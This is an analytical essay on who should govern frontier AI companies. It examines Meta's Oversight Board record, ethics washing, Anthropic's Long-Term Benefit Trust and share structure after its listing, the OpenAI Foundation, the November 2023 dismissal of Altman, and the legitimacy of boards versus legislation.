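| Status of the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
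| Published evidence shows that Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published evidence shows that Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports having done it, or doing it already, without published evidence | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta left it out of its reply or reframed it | 26 |

Only the first two rows are recommendations that Meta has demonstrably adopted in whole or in part. They come to 107 out of 317, or about a third. The Board reaches 74% by adding recommendations that are still in progress and those that Meta reports as done or already part of its work. (The first four rows actually add up to about 77%, and the report doesn't explain the difference.)

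Meta uses an even looser standard in its own figures. In 2022 it claimed credit for 75% of 130 recommendations, including those it was only "exploring the feasibility" of carrying out. Using an earlier company report, Gizmodo found that Facebook had fully carried out 12 of 69. That count also relied on Facebook's own figures, and nobody outside Meta and the Board appears to have published a complete independent one. Such a count would be difficult because, as Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board* explains, even the Board needs data from Meta to check whether the company has kept its promises.

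A third of the recommendations is still a substantial number of changes. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in 2024 after the Board recommended it. It also relaxed its rules on "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr" that had led to more removals than any other word. But the adoption rate doesn't measure how difficult the requests were, and the Board could raise it by asking for things Meta already wanted to do.

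In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on insults against gay people and women. This was the largest decision about speech on Facebook in years, and the Oversight Board had no binding power over it. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board criticised the changes in April and made 17 recommendations. Dawn (2025) reports that the Board thought Meta had acted "hastily", and cites the campaigner Jan Penfrat's view that effective oversight needs the power to change how the platforms work as a whole. More than a year after the overhaul, Meta still listed a request to study the effects of the new rules on LGBT people under "Assessing Feasibility".

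### A similar body for AI companies

In July 2026, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, both members of the Oversight Board, urged frontier AI companies to set up similar bodies. Under their proposal, each company would have an independent body that reviews whether specific decisions fit the company's stated values and publishes its reasoning. The body would have irrevocable funding and members from around the world, who would serve fixed, staggered terms and could be removed only for cause. Its charter would state which of its findings bind the company and which are advisory, and the company would have to respond publicly to both.

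They also want a standard that the company can't rewrite when it becomes inconvenient. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law. An AI company could use its charter or a document like Claude's constitution, though Yoshino and Lemos say the constitution currently has no enforcement mechanism.

As members of the Oversight Board, they have an interest in its reputation, though they concede that it is "far from perfect". A harder problem is that its model may not transfer well to AI companies. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. It can decide so few cases because a single post seldom matters much and Meta can restore it later. A frontier AI company makes a few enormous decisions a year, and it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Human rights law also offers little guidance on whether anyone can wrong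 an AI system, or whether a 1 in a million chance of extinction is acceptable.

Binding rulings would suit smaller, repeated decisions better than major launches. For instance, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected companies, an outside body could have heard appeals from hospitals or small firms that were turned down, applied a published standard and ordered the company to grant access. Each ruling would affect one customer, and the company could withdraw access if something went wrong. On a major launch, the same body could publish its opinion but leave the decision to the directors, who are legally responsible for it.

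The Oversight Board may move in this direction. AFP's *Facebook 'supreme court' admits 'frustrations' in 5 years of work* (2025) reports that the board plans to look more closely at the responsible use of AI tools. An AI company that hired an existing body would have less influence over who sits on it than a company that created its own.

### Ethics washing

Critics describe many of these bodies as ethics washing, which means using a show of ethical concern to avoid real change. Ben Wagner made an early version of the charge in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), arguing that technology companies favoured ethics because it was easier to live with than law. Applied to advisory bodies, the argument runs:

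1. A company gains trust by having an ethics body.
2. It gains this trust whether or not it follows the advice.
3. A body without binding power can't make the company follow advice that costs money.
4. So the company will take the trust and ignore the costly advice.
5. People who trust the company will press less hard for laws, so the body does more harm than good.

Companies often, but not always, set up outside advisory bodies just for good publicity. Google's council brought the company a week of terrible publicity, and a company that only wanted praise would have done better to publish another list of principles.

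The second premise holds only while the advice is secret, because customers can't blame a company for ignoring advice they never see. Once the advice is public, ignoring it can hurt the company, as Axon found when nine advisers resigned and explained why. The advice of OpenAI's council seems to have become public only because someone described it to the Wall Street Journal. Without the leak, OpenAI could have launched the feature and still presented the council as proof that it was being careful.

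Defenders of advisory bodies mostly dispute the third premise. Advice can change a decision without binding anyone, because the people who decide may not have thought of the problem. It can also help other people who have power. An employee or investor who opposes a launch is in a stronger position with eight experts on her side. Advice can also have legal weight, since directors who received a written warning can't later claim that nobody told them.

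These are good replies, but they fit cases where following the advice cost little or somebody powerful already agreed with it. Axon had no face-recognition camera on sale in 2019, so it gave up only future income. OpenAI's investors already wanted to drop the erotica. None of the companies described here gave up a large, established source of profit only because an advisory body told it to. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim about advice, but close to true for advice that would be expensive to follow and has no other support.

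There is less evidence for the last step. A respected council could plausibly make legislators feel less urgency, and Meta has held up its Oversight Board as a model that regulators are looking to (Turner 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). But advisers sometimes give legislators material they can use. Yoshino and Lemos call for both legislation and outside oversight in the same article. Whether an advisory body delays a law probably depends on what its members say when legislators ask them whether a law is needed.

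### When companies listened

| Episode | Did the company ask before it committed itself? | Could the public read the advice? | Did anyone else push the same way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geron, stem cells | No, the research was under way | Yes | Yes, management wanted approval | Followed, at little cost |
| Axon, face recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes, civil rights groups | Followed for about six years |
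| Axon, drones in schools | No | Yes | Yes, public outcry | Paused, after an announcement |
| OpenAI, erotica | No | Only through a leak | Yes, staff and investors | Dropped, two months later |
| Meta, single posts | Yes, under its agreement with the Board | Yes | Often not | Followed |
| Meta, US fact-checking | No | Yes | Yes, many fact-checkers | Not reversed |

Asking advisers early seems to matter, though a few cases can't prove much, especially as journalists report a council's collapse more readily than its quiet successes. Smith and Altman had each announced a product before their advisers could object, so following the advice meant a public retreat. Meta's fact-checking decisions offer a closer comparison, because the company and the advisers stayed the same. Meta didn't wait for the Board's opinion before replacing fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system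 in which users write the corrections. The Board advised on which other countries should get Community Notes before the system was introduced there, and in June 2026 Meta agreed to carry out part of that advice.

In every case where a company changed its plans in response to nonbinding advice, outside pressure also played a part. The Oversight Board's rulings on Meta posts are the exception, because Meta had promised in advance to obey them. That promise is easier to keep because each ruling is narrow. A company that promised to obey an outside body on everything would probably break its promise once obeying would cost it a billion dollars.

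Publishing a council's advice matters partly because it puts pressure on the company. It can also make advisers more cautious, and some advice about dangerous models has to stay secret for a while. A company could let the council publish its conclusion and how it voted immediately, then publish its full reasons six months later with only the security details removed.

For the medicine-design model, the board could appoint a council that includes doctors from countries where an epidemic would probably spread, and pay its members in advance for a fixed term. Management would consult the council before announcing the model or promising it to any customer. The council would send its opinion straight to the directors, who would have to answer it in writing before voting. The directors could reject the advice, but they would have to publish their reasons under their own names, and the council could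 reply.

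## Independence: who appoints the directors, and whether they can refuse

Advice and committees can give directors good reasons to refuse a launch, but directors also need to be able to act on them. A director who may have to refuse the chief executive needs more independence than stock exchanges require.

| Part of independence | What to ask about a director |
|---|---|
| No financial stake | Would she lose money if the company earned less? |
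| Secure tenure | Can the people she might refuse remove her, or decline to renew her term? |
| Own information | Can she find out what is wrong without relying on management? |
| Staying power | If she and her colleagues refuse, will the refusal still stand a month later? |

Staying power is the easiest part to overlook because it doesn't depend on the director. Suppose a board votes four to three against releasing the medicine-design model, and a retired surgeon casts the deciding vote. She takes a flat fee, owns no shares and can't be removed for three years, and she has gone through the test results with an engineer hired by the board. The next morning the chief executive says he is leaving for a competitor, and 300 of the company's 400 engineers sign a letter promising to follow him. The surgeon can keep her seat, but her refusal fails because most of the engineers will soon be building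 the same model for the competitor.

Directors who expect this may give way before anyone threatens them. Suppose that blocking the launch would prevent 100 deaths, and that the surgeon could prevent 60 deaths through later decisions if she kept her influence. Let *q* be the chance that a refusal lasts. She does more good by refusing only if 100*q* > 60(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above 37.5%. A board that never clashes with management may agree with it, or its directors may expect to lose.

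A trust or foundation that elects directors to keep a company to its mission can choose people with no stake in the company and protect them from removal, but it has much less influence over whether the engineers stay.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it called the trust an experiment that had created "a different kind of stockholder". The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents this class as the company's main addition to the usual form of a public benefit corporation. The trust now holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and whose only regular use is to elect and remove some of the directors.

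The trustees don't run the company, and they can't dismiss its chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the 2026 prospectus doesn't give them that power. To remove the chief executive, they would have to elect directors willing to do so. They also advise the board and management.

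After a year-long search, Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms. By October 2026 there were four trustees, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs.

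One-year terms protect trustees from the company but not from one another, since a lone dissenter could lose her seat within months. Trustees can also go on to work for the company. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been a demanding trustee until his last day, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a financial reason not to anger the people who would hire him, even if he owns no shares. Anthropic could fix this by refusing to employ trustees for two years after they leave the trust.

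The trust has some right to information, but it falls well short of a right to read any test result. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to object through their directors.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He has a point, since none of the four current trustees is best known for work on AI safety. Whether this matters depends on the trustees' task. They need technical help to tell whether a safety test is good, but for deciding who should bear a risk, Shah's experience of deciding which patients get scarce medicines is at least as relevant as expertise in AI safety.

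### The founders' half of the vote

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 with five classes of stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out who holds them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share on general matters |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
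| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that nobody who buys shares on the stock market will be able to outvote the founders on these matters.

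Dario Amodei and the six other founders each have one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can normally decide. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, and that if they can't agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders. It also reports that the share's weight adjusts when the company issues new stock, so the founders can sell most of their own shares and keep 50.1%.

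The founders can lose this control. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Reuters, the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, with only one group up for election each year.

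The founders therefore have very secure control, but also a large financial stake. Each holds more than 240 million Class A shares, counting some options. They have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, which weakens their motive to seek profit but still leaves each with a fortune that depends on the share price.

### Who fills the seventh seat

The board has seven seats, and accounts differ on how many the trust controls. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint and remove four directors, leaving three to the general vote. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a condensed version of a CTV News story, the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth. Appointing or removing the fourth requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which, according to the story, the founders are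 expected to control.

Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who will make up a majority of the board, or at least four of its seven seats. The cover doesn't mention the committee, but the word "generally" leaves room for a condition on one of those seats. Both accounts could therefore be right if the trust fills four seats but needs the committee's agreement for one. The cover doesn't confirm that condition, but it also doesn't establish that the trust can fill all four seats alone.

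The difference would matter most in a crisis. Suppose the trustees conclude that Amodei should be dismissed, and the three directors elected by the general vote support him. If the trust controls four seats outright, it can replace any Class T director who won't vote to dismiss him, and it wins by four to three. If it needs the committee's consent for one seat, it can count on only three votes, and the director in that seat decides the outcome. That director would have more secure tenure than anyone else on the board, because neither side could remove him or her alone, but the trust could not be sure of a majority.

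Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee, where she can help choose directors.

The trust has also left a seat empty. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the trustees had not replaced him, according to loops. The trust had elected only three of the six remaining directors, so for more than four months it lacked the majority it had a right to. The charter in force before the listing let Amodei, the chief executive, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

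### Changing or overruling the trust

In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to have the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the stockholders, but it added "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. The company reasoned that nobody gets such a structure right on the first attempt, and that mistakes would be easier to correct early.

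A paper described in Fortune (2026) compares Anthropic with OpenAI and treats this override as a kill switch. According to the paper, Anthropic still has the better structure but hasn't solved the underlying conflict between mission and money.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out how many votes it takes to override the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a threshold of 85% of the general voting power from an earlier version of Anthropic's charter, but AI Lab Watch wasn't sure that this was the override provision. According to loops, the September 2026 version had no provision for overruling the trust. loops inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

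The listing changed who can override the trust. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders no longer need outside investors to agree and can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This protects the trust from a hostile fund that buys up stock, but not from the people whose decisions the trust exists to check. The founders and staff would be most likely to override a refusal that angered them both, which is also when Anthropic would most need the trust.

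### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power over its company. Under its agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director, not just a majority, without the consent of any company committee.

But the two boards have nearly the same members. If nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, as one commenter counted, any majority on the foundation's board needs at least four of those nine. A foundation director who wanted to replace the company's directors for approving a dangerous launch would have to ask people who took part in that decision to vote for their own removal. The foundation keeps all its legal powers, but the overlap makes it a weaker check on the company.

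The foundation also owns 26% of the company. If refusing a launch reduced the company's value by $100 billion, the foundation's stake would fall by $26 billion. None of that money belongs to its directors, so each may pass the test of having no financial stake. But the foundation makes grants, and its directors could honestly believe that $26 billion of medical research would do more good than the refusal. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar at UCLA, thinks the 2025 agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but she told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

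The agreement may not be permanent either. One expert told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it, should the structure lower the share price when the company goes public.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors have already used the strongest power a board has, which is to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 a nonprofit's board governed the whole organisation, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

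On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had almost no warning. Other investors and most of the staff also wanted Altman back. Many employees owned stakes in the company and expected to sell some in a deal that valued it at more than $80 billion. On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them there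 unless the directors resigned.

The directors gave in late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. They found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct didn't require it. They also found that the board acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, had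 joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. Their part in that deal doesn't make the findings wrong, but the findings would have been easier to trust if OpenAI had published the full report.

Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper Altman disliked, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. OpenAI replied by pointing to the WilmerHale findings. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a board can lose trust in a chief executive partly over what he tells it about safety without thinking that any particular product is unsafe.

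Sutskever testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever hadn't checked all of it with the people involved. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared that Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions vanish. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He also testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced, and that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

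### Which part failed

OpenAI's outside directors owned no shares in the company, and neither investors nor employees could vote them out. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left the board only because they agreed to.

The directors' information was weaker. If Toner is right, they had spent years hearing about important events late or not at all. When they got detailed evidence, it came mainly from two executives, both of whom backed Altman's return within days. The directors may have kept quiet in public partly to protect these sources, but they were asking 770 people to accept the loss of a popular leader without telling them what he had done.

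The directors could not hold out. They had the legal right to ignore the letter, but nearly all the employees might then have left for Microsoft and continued the same work with no nonprofit above them, leaving the directors with authority over a company that no longer mattered. Toner and McCauley argued in a 2024 essay for The Economist that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments have to regulate AI companies.

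A better-prepared board could have chosen a successor whom the staff respected, warned Microsoft, and published its evidence on the first day. Some employees would then surely have hesitated to sign. But the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have encouraged them to do so, and California law makes it very hard to stop employees from joining a competitor. The directors' worst mistake was probably misjudging how the staff would react, since they acted as if their decision was likely to last.

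The episode is an imperfect test of ethical refusal, because the directors weren't rejecting a product. It is still the best evidence available, because every other refusal depends on the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive who knows that the staff will bring him back has less reason to obey a board that tells him to delay a launch.

That weekend, Anthropic's clients and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she thought it could. Israel was right that the trustees can't dismiss anyone from the company, but the directors can, and Anthropic's engineers are as free to leave as OpenAI's were. After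 the listing, Anthropic's staff may not need to threaten to resign, if Mowshowitz is right that they and the founders can overrule the trust by voting. A crisis like OpenAI's is therefore less likely at Anthropic, partly because the trustees would find it harder to cause one.

A board can prepare for a refusal by keeping a successor ready and holding enough cash for the company to operate for a year without new investment. It can ask major suppliers to agree in their contracts not to cut off computing power because of a safety decision. It can also tell recruits, before they accept their shares, that the board may one day give up a great deal of money. These steps don't guarantee that people will stay, but they make a refusal more likely to last.

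### The promise Anthropic dropped

Most pressure on a board never leads to a public fight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards that the company's models need as they become more dangerous. It used to include a promise to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and the company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind only itself while competitors were racing ahead.

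Under the previous version, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. If the company followed this procedure, the directors must have voted to approve the new version. The trustees had a right to be heard, but the directors could approve it over their objections. A trustee who thought it was a serious mistake could only try to persuade the directors, or persuade her fellow trustees to replace some of them, which is a drastic response to a disagreement over policy.

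The board's approval doesn't show that the directors lacked independence, because Kaplan's argument might be correct and an entirely independent director could accept it. If a careful company pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones could end up with the most capable models. But competitors will be moving ahead in almost any situation where a pause would be expensive, so the company could use the same argument to set aside its promise nearly every time the promise mattered. Anthropic has kept to Kaplan's position. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

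The trustees' advice would be better evidence of their independence than the approval itself. If they objected and the directors answered with reasons, the procedure worked, even though the company dropped the promise. If they first heard about the policy when the text was finished, a few days before the vote, consulting them was close to a formality. Anthropic could make the next case easier to judge by requiring the trust's consent to any change that weakens a safety commitment and publishing the trustees' opinion with the new policy.

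### What corrects an insulated board

A shareholder could object that all this protection makes mistakes harder to correct. Investors have a reason to notice when a company goes wrong, because they lose money. Directors who don't answer to them can be wrong for years. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, warns that some leaders in Silicon Valley work in an echo chamber where everyone believes the work benefits humanity and people may not ask how to measure the benefit. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's warning that its decisions might lower the value of its stock also covers investors' long-term interests.

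The usual reply is that the law still binds the directors. Anthropic's charter commits them to its public benefit purpose, and the provisions on that purpose stay in force even if the Class T share passes to someone who doesn't care about the mission. Stockholders with a large enough holding can sue. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points to Twitter's directors, who in 2022 had to choose between accepting Elon Musk's high price and resisting him. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, he says, they could have been required to consider more than shareholders' gains.

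This reply is convincing about directors who betray their duty, but weak about directors who make honest mistakes. A judge can stop directors who enrich themselves or openly abandon the purpose, but won't ask whether an honest and informed decision was correct. A board would almost certainly win in court if it sincerely but wrongly believed that humanity would be safest with its own company building the most powerful model first. The trust offers little help to outsiders either, because it serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for neglecting them.

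Investors, however, only correct some kinds of mistake. They helped to end OpenAI's plan for erotica, which threatened the company's reputation and promised little profit. In November 2023 they pushed just as hard to restore a chief executive whose board said it could no longer trust him. They are good at noticing wasted money, but they have much less reason to object to a profitable product that harms people who aren't shareholders. Giving them back control of the board would make wasteful decisions less likely, but profitable and harmful ones more likely.

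Investors could have a say without being able to reverse a particular refusal. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large shareholders, wants companies with unequal voting rights to end them within seven years of listing. Anthropic's founders can normally keep their 50.1% as long as three of them remain eligible. The company could instead ask Class A shareholders in 2033 whether to renew it. Shareholders would then have seven years of decisions to judge, so a single cancelled model would be unlikely to determine their vote.

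## Whether a company's board should decide such questions at all

Directors who don't have to fear investors or the chief executive can act on their own moral judgment. But if a launch would endanger strangers, they also need legitimacy, which is the right, and not just the power, to make a decision that binds or endangers others.

Being competent to decide such questions doesn't give a board the right to decide them. The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that someone may know better than everyone else what to do without being entitled to make them do it. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would save her patient still may not operate if he refuses.

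Legal authority doesn't give a board the right to risk people's lives either. Under Delaware law, informed and disinterested directors can approve the medicine-design model despite its 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic. But that law mainly governs what directors owe the company and its stockholders. Most of the million people who might die own no shares and can't vote in Delaware, so the law is no evidence that they agreed to the risk. Even a wise board that follows the law may therefore have no right to impose it on them.

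### The argument against boards

1. People whom a decision gravely affects should have a say in it.
2. A board's decisions about advanced AI can gravely affect people to whom the board doesn't answer.
3. So boards should not make those decisions.

Nozick had a counterexample to the first premise. If four men propose to a woman, her choice gravely affects all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. But the men have no claim on her, so she wrongs none of them by refusing. People do have a claim not to be killed, so the premise is much more plausible if it covers only decisions that endanger their lives.

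*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example in which three people can each start a project that would affect millions of others. Two of the three favour the project, but almost all of the millions think it would do more harm than good. It might seem morally better to let everyone affected vote than to let the three decide, though the paper leaves the question open.

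The premise that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too demanding if taken literally. Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that it would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Every driver endangers pedestrians, but pedestrians vote for the legislators who set speed limits rather than voting on each journey. A say in who sets the limits is probably enough for people affected by AI too, although future people and AI systems can't vote and would need somebody to represent them.

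Most of the world's people have no way to hold an AI company's directors to account. Directors answer to whoever elects them and, within narrow limits, to judges. Californians have a slight indirect say over OpenAI, because they elect the attorney general who supervises its foundation. Anthropic's trust is supposed to serve humanity, but Yoshino and Lemos write that it works in "near-total opacity", and nobody outside the company can vote a trustee out. Surveys and meetings let outsiders speak to the directors but not replace them.

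### What happens if directors decline to decide

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion holds only if somebody else can make the decision. Suppose the directors accept the argument and take the epidemic risk off their agenda. If management may launch unless the board objects, the model launches on schedule and the directors have accepted the risk without examining it. If they hold the model back until somebody with a better right to decide can do so, some patients will die while they wait for it.

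On most ethical views other than utilitarianism, a board needs a much stronger right to approve a launch than to refuse one, because launching exposes strangers to a new danger, while holding back leaves them with the dangers they already faced. Utilitarians would reject this distinction because they consider a death equally bad whether the company causes it by launching or fails to prevent it by holding back.

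Another reply is that law is too slow. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Bostrom, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), argues that some decisions will also be too new and technical for any rule to cover, and compares the people who make them to commanders in the field.

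Both are probably right, but this shows only that boards will have to make some of these decisions for now. The lack of a law doesn't give them the right to decide however they like.

Governments may also judge these questions worse than boards do. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. A secret government AI project could give the public even less say than a listed company does. That is a good reason to be careful about which part of government decides and who can check it. But it doesn't justify giving a board the final say, because being wiser than the government wouldn't give directors a right to endanger people.

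### Four views on who should decide

In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) argue from experience that the pressure of profit is too strong for a company to govern itself reliably. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge even after it created a business to raise money. Toner and McCauley write that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, but that its attempt failed. They want governments to start building effective regulation now.

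The board's failure in November 2023 is strong evidence against relying on directors, because few companies have tried as hard to put a mission above profit. Still, one failure can't prove that every design will fail, and a better-prepared board might have done better. Toner and McCauley's argument concerns whether directors can be relied on. A board that could resist any amount of money would answer that argument but not the one from legitimacy. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) comes closer to the legitimacy argument. It told a Senate subcommittee about a gap between the discussion inside leading AI companies and the discussion outside. That gap bears on legitimacy because people can't have much say in plans they haven't heard about.

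Amodei wants both law and self-governance. He largely agrees with Toner and McCauley about profit. In a January 2026 essay, which Glenn Lockwood quotes on his website, he wrote that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI systems acting on their own, and that "the only solution is legislation". In June he proposed rules like those for aircraft. A qualified outside body would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

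He limits the government's power to those four dangers and wants safeguards against political favouritism, because he doesn't think it is safe to leave such capable AI entirely to governments or entirely to companies. He also warns that rigid rules can miss what matters. Anthropic learned from its own scaling policy that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the effort to things that hardly matter while leaving out some of the biggest risks. A company can correct such a list much faster than a legislature can, but the same flexibility let Anthropic drop its promise to pause.

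Amodei runs a company that says it is careful, so he would benefit from a law that made his competitors equally careful. His plan still answers the argument against boards better than the others do, at least for the four dangers, because the final decision would be made by officials whom some of the people at risk can vote out. The board would still decide about the campaign model, the tests that might distress an AI system, and which customers may use a model like Mythos.

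The Trump administration would leave nearly all such questions to the companies. When six of them signed the White House Accord in September 2026, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The main reason is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump has said (Business Standard). If American companies wait for permission and Chinese ones don't, the most important decisions about AI could pass to a government that Americans can't vote out.

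The administration could also claim some legitimacy for this policy, because American voters elected the president who chose to rely on the companies. But an American election cannot authorise a company to endanger people in other countries, such as Brazil. Somebody who delegates a dangerous decision also normally keeps a way to check it and take it back, as legislators do when they license a nuclear plant. The accord is voluntary, although its text allows that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

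Under Bostrom's model, companies would develop AI within rules set by a government, and people, charities and governments all over the world could buy voting shares in them. He points out that if the United States nationalised the work, 95.8% of humanity would have no ownership or influence. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts ownership of such a project at about 0.96 and the world's ownership of shares at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. He doesn't claim to be very confident in the model, and he proposed it partly so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

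Votes would then depend on wealth, not on who is in danger. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but he asks what realistic alternative would give them more, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. That would help if the shares carried real power, but under Anthropic's share structure, outside investors can't outvote the seven founders on general matters, however many shares they buy. Shareholders also have a reason to approve a risky launch, because they get the profit and share the danger with everyone else. Wider ownership would therefore do more to distribute the money from AI fairly than to give people control over the risks.

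### What the new AI laws require

Legislators have begun to set some limits.

| Law | Models covered | Main duty | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, in more detail | 72 hours |
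| EU AI Act | General models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test the model and reduce the risks | Without undue delay |

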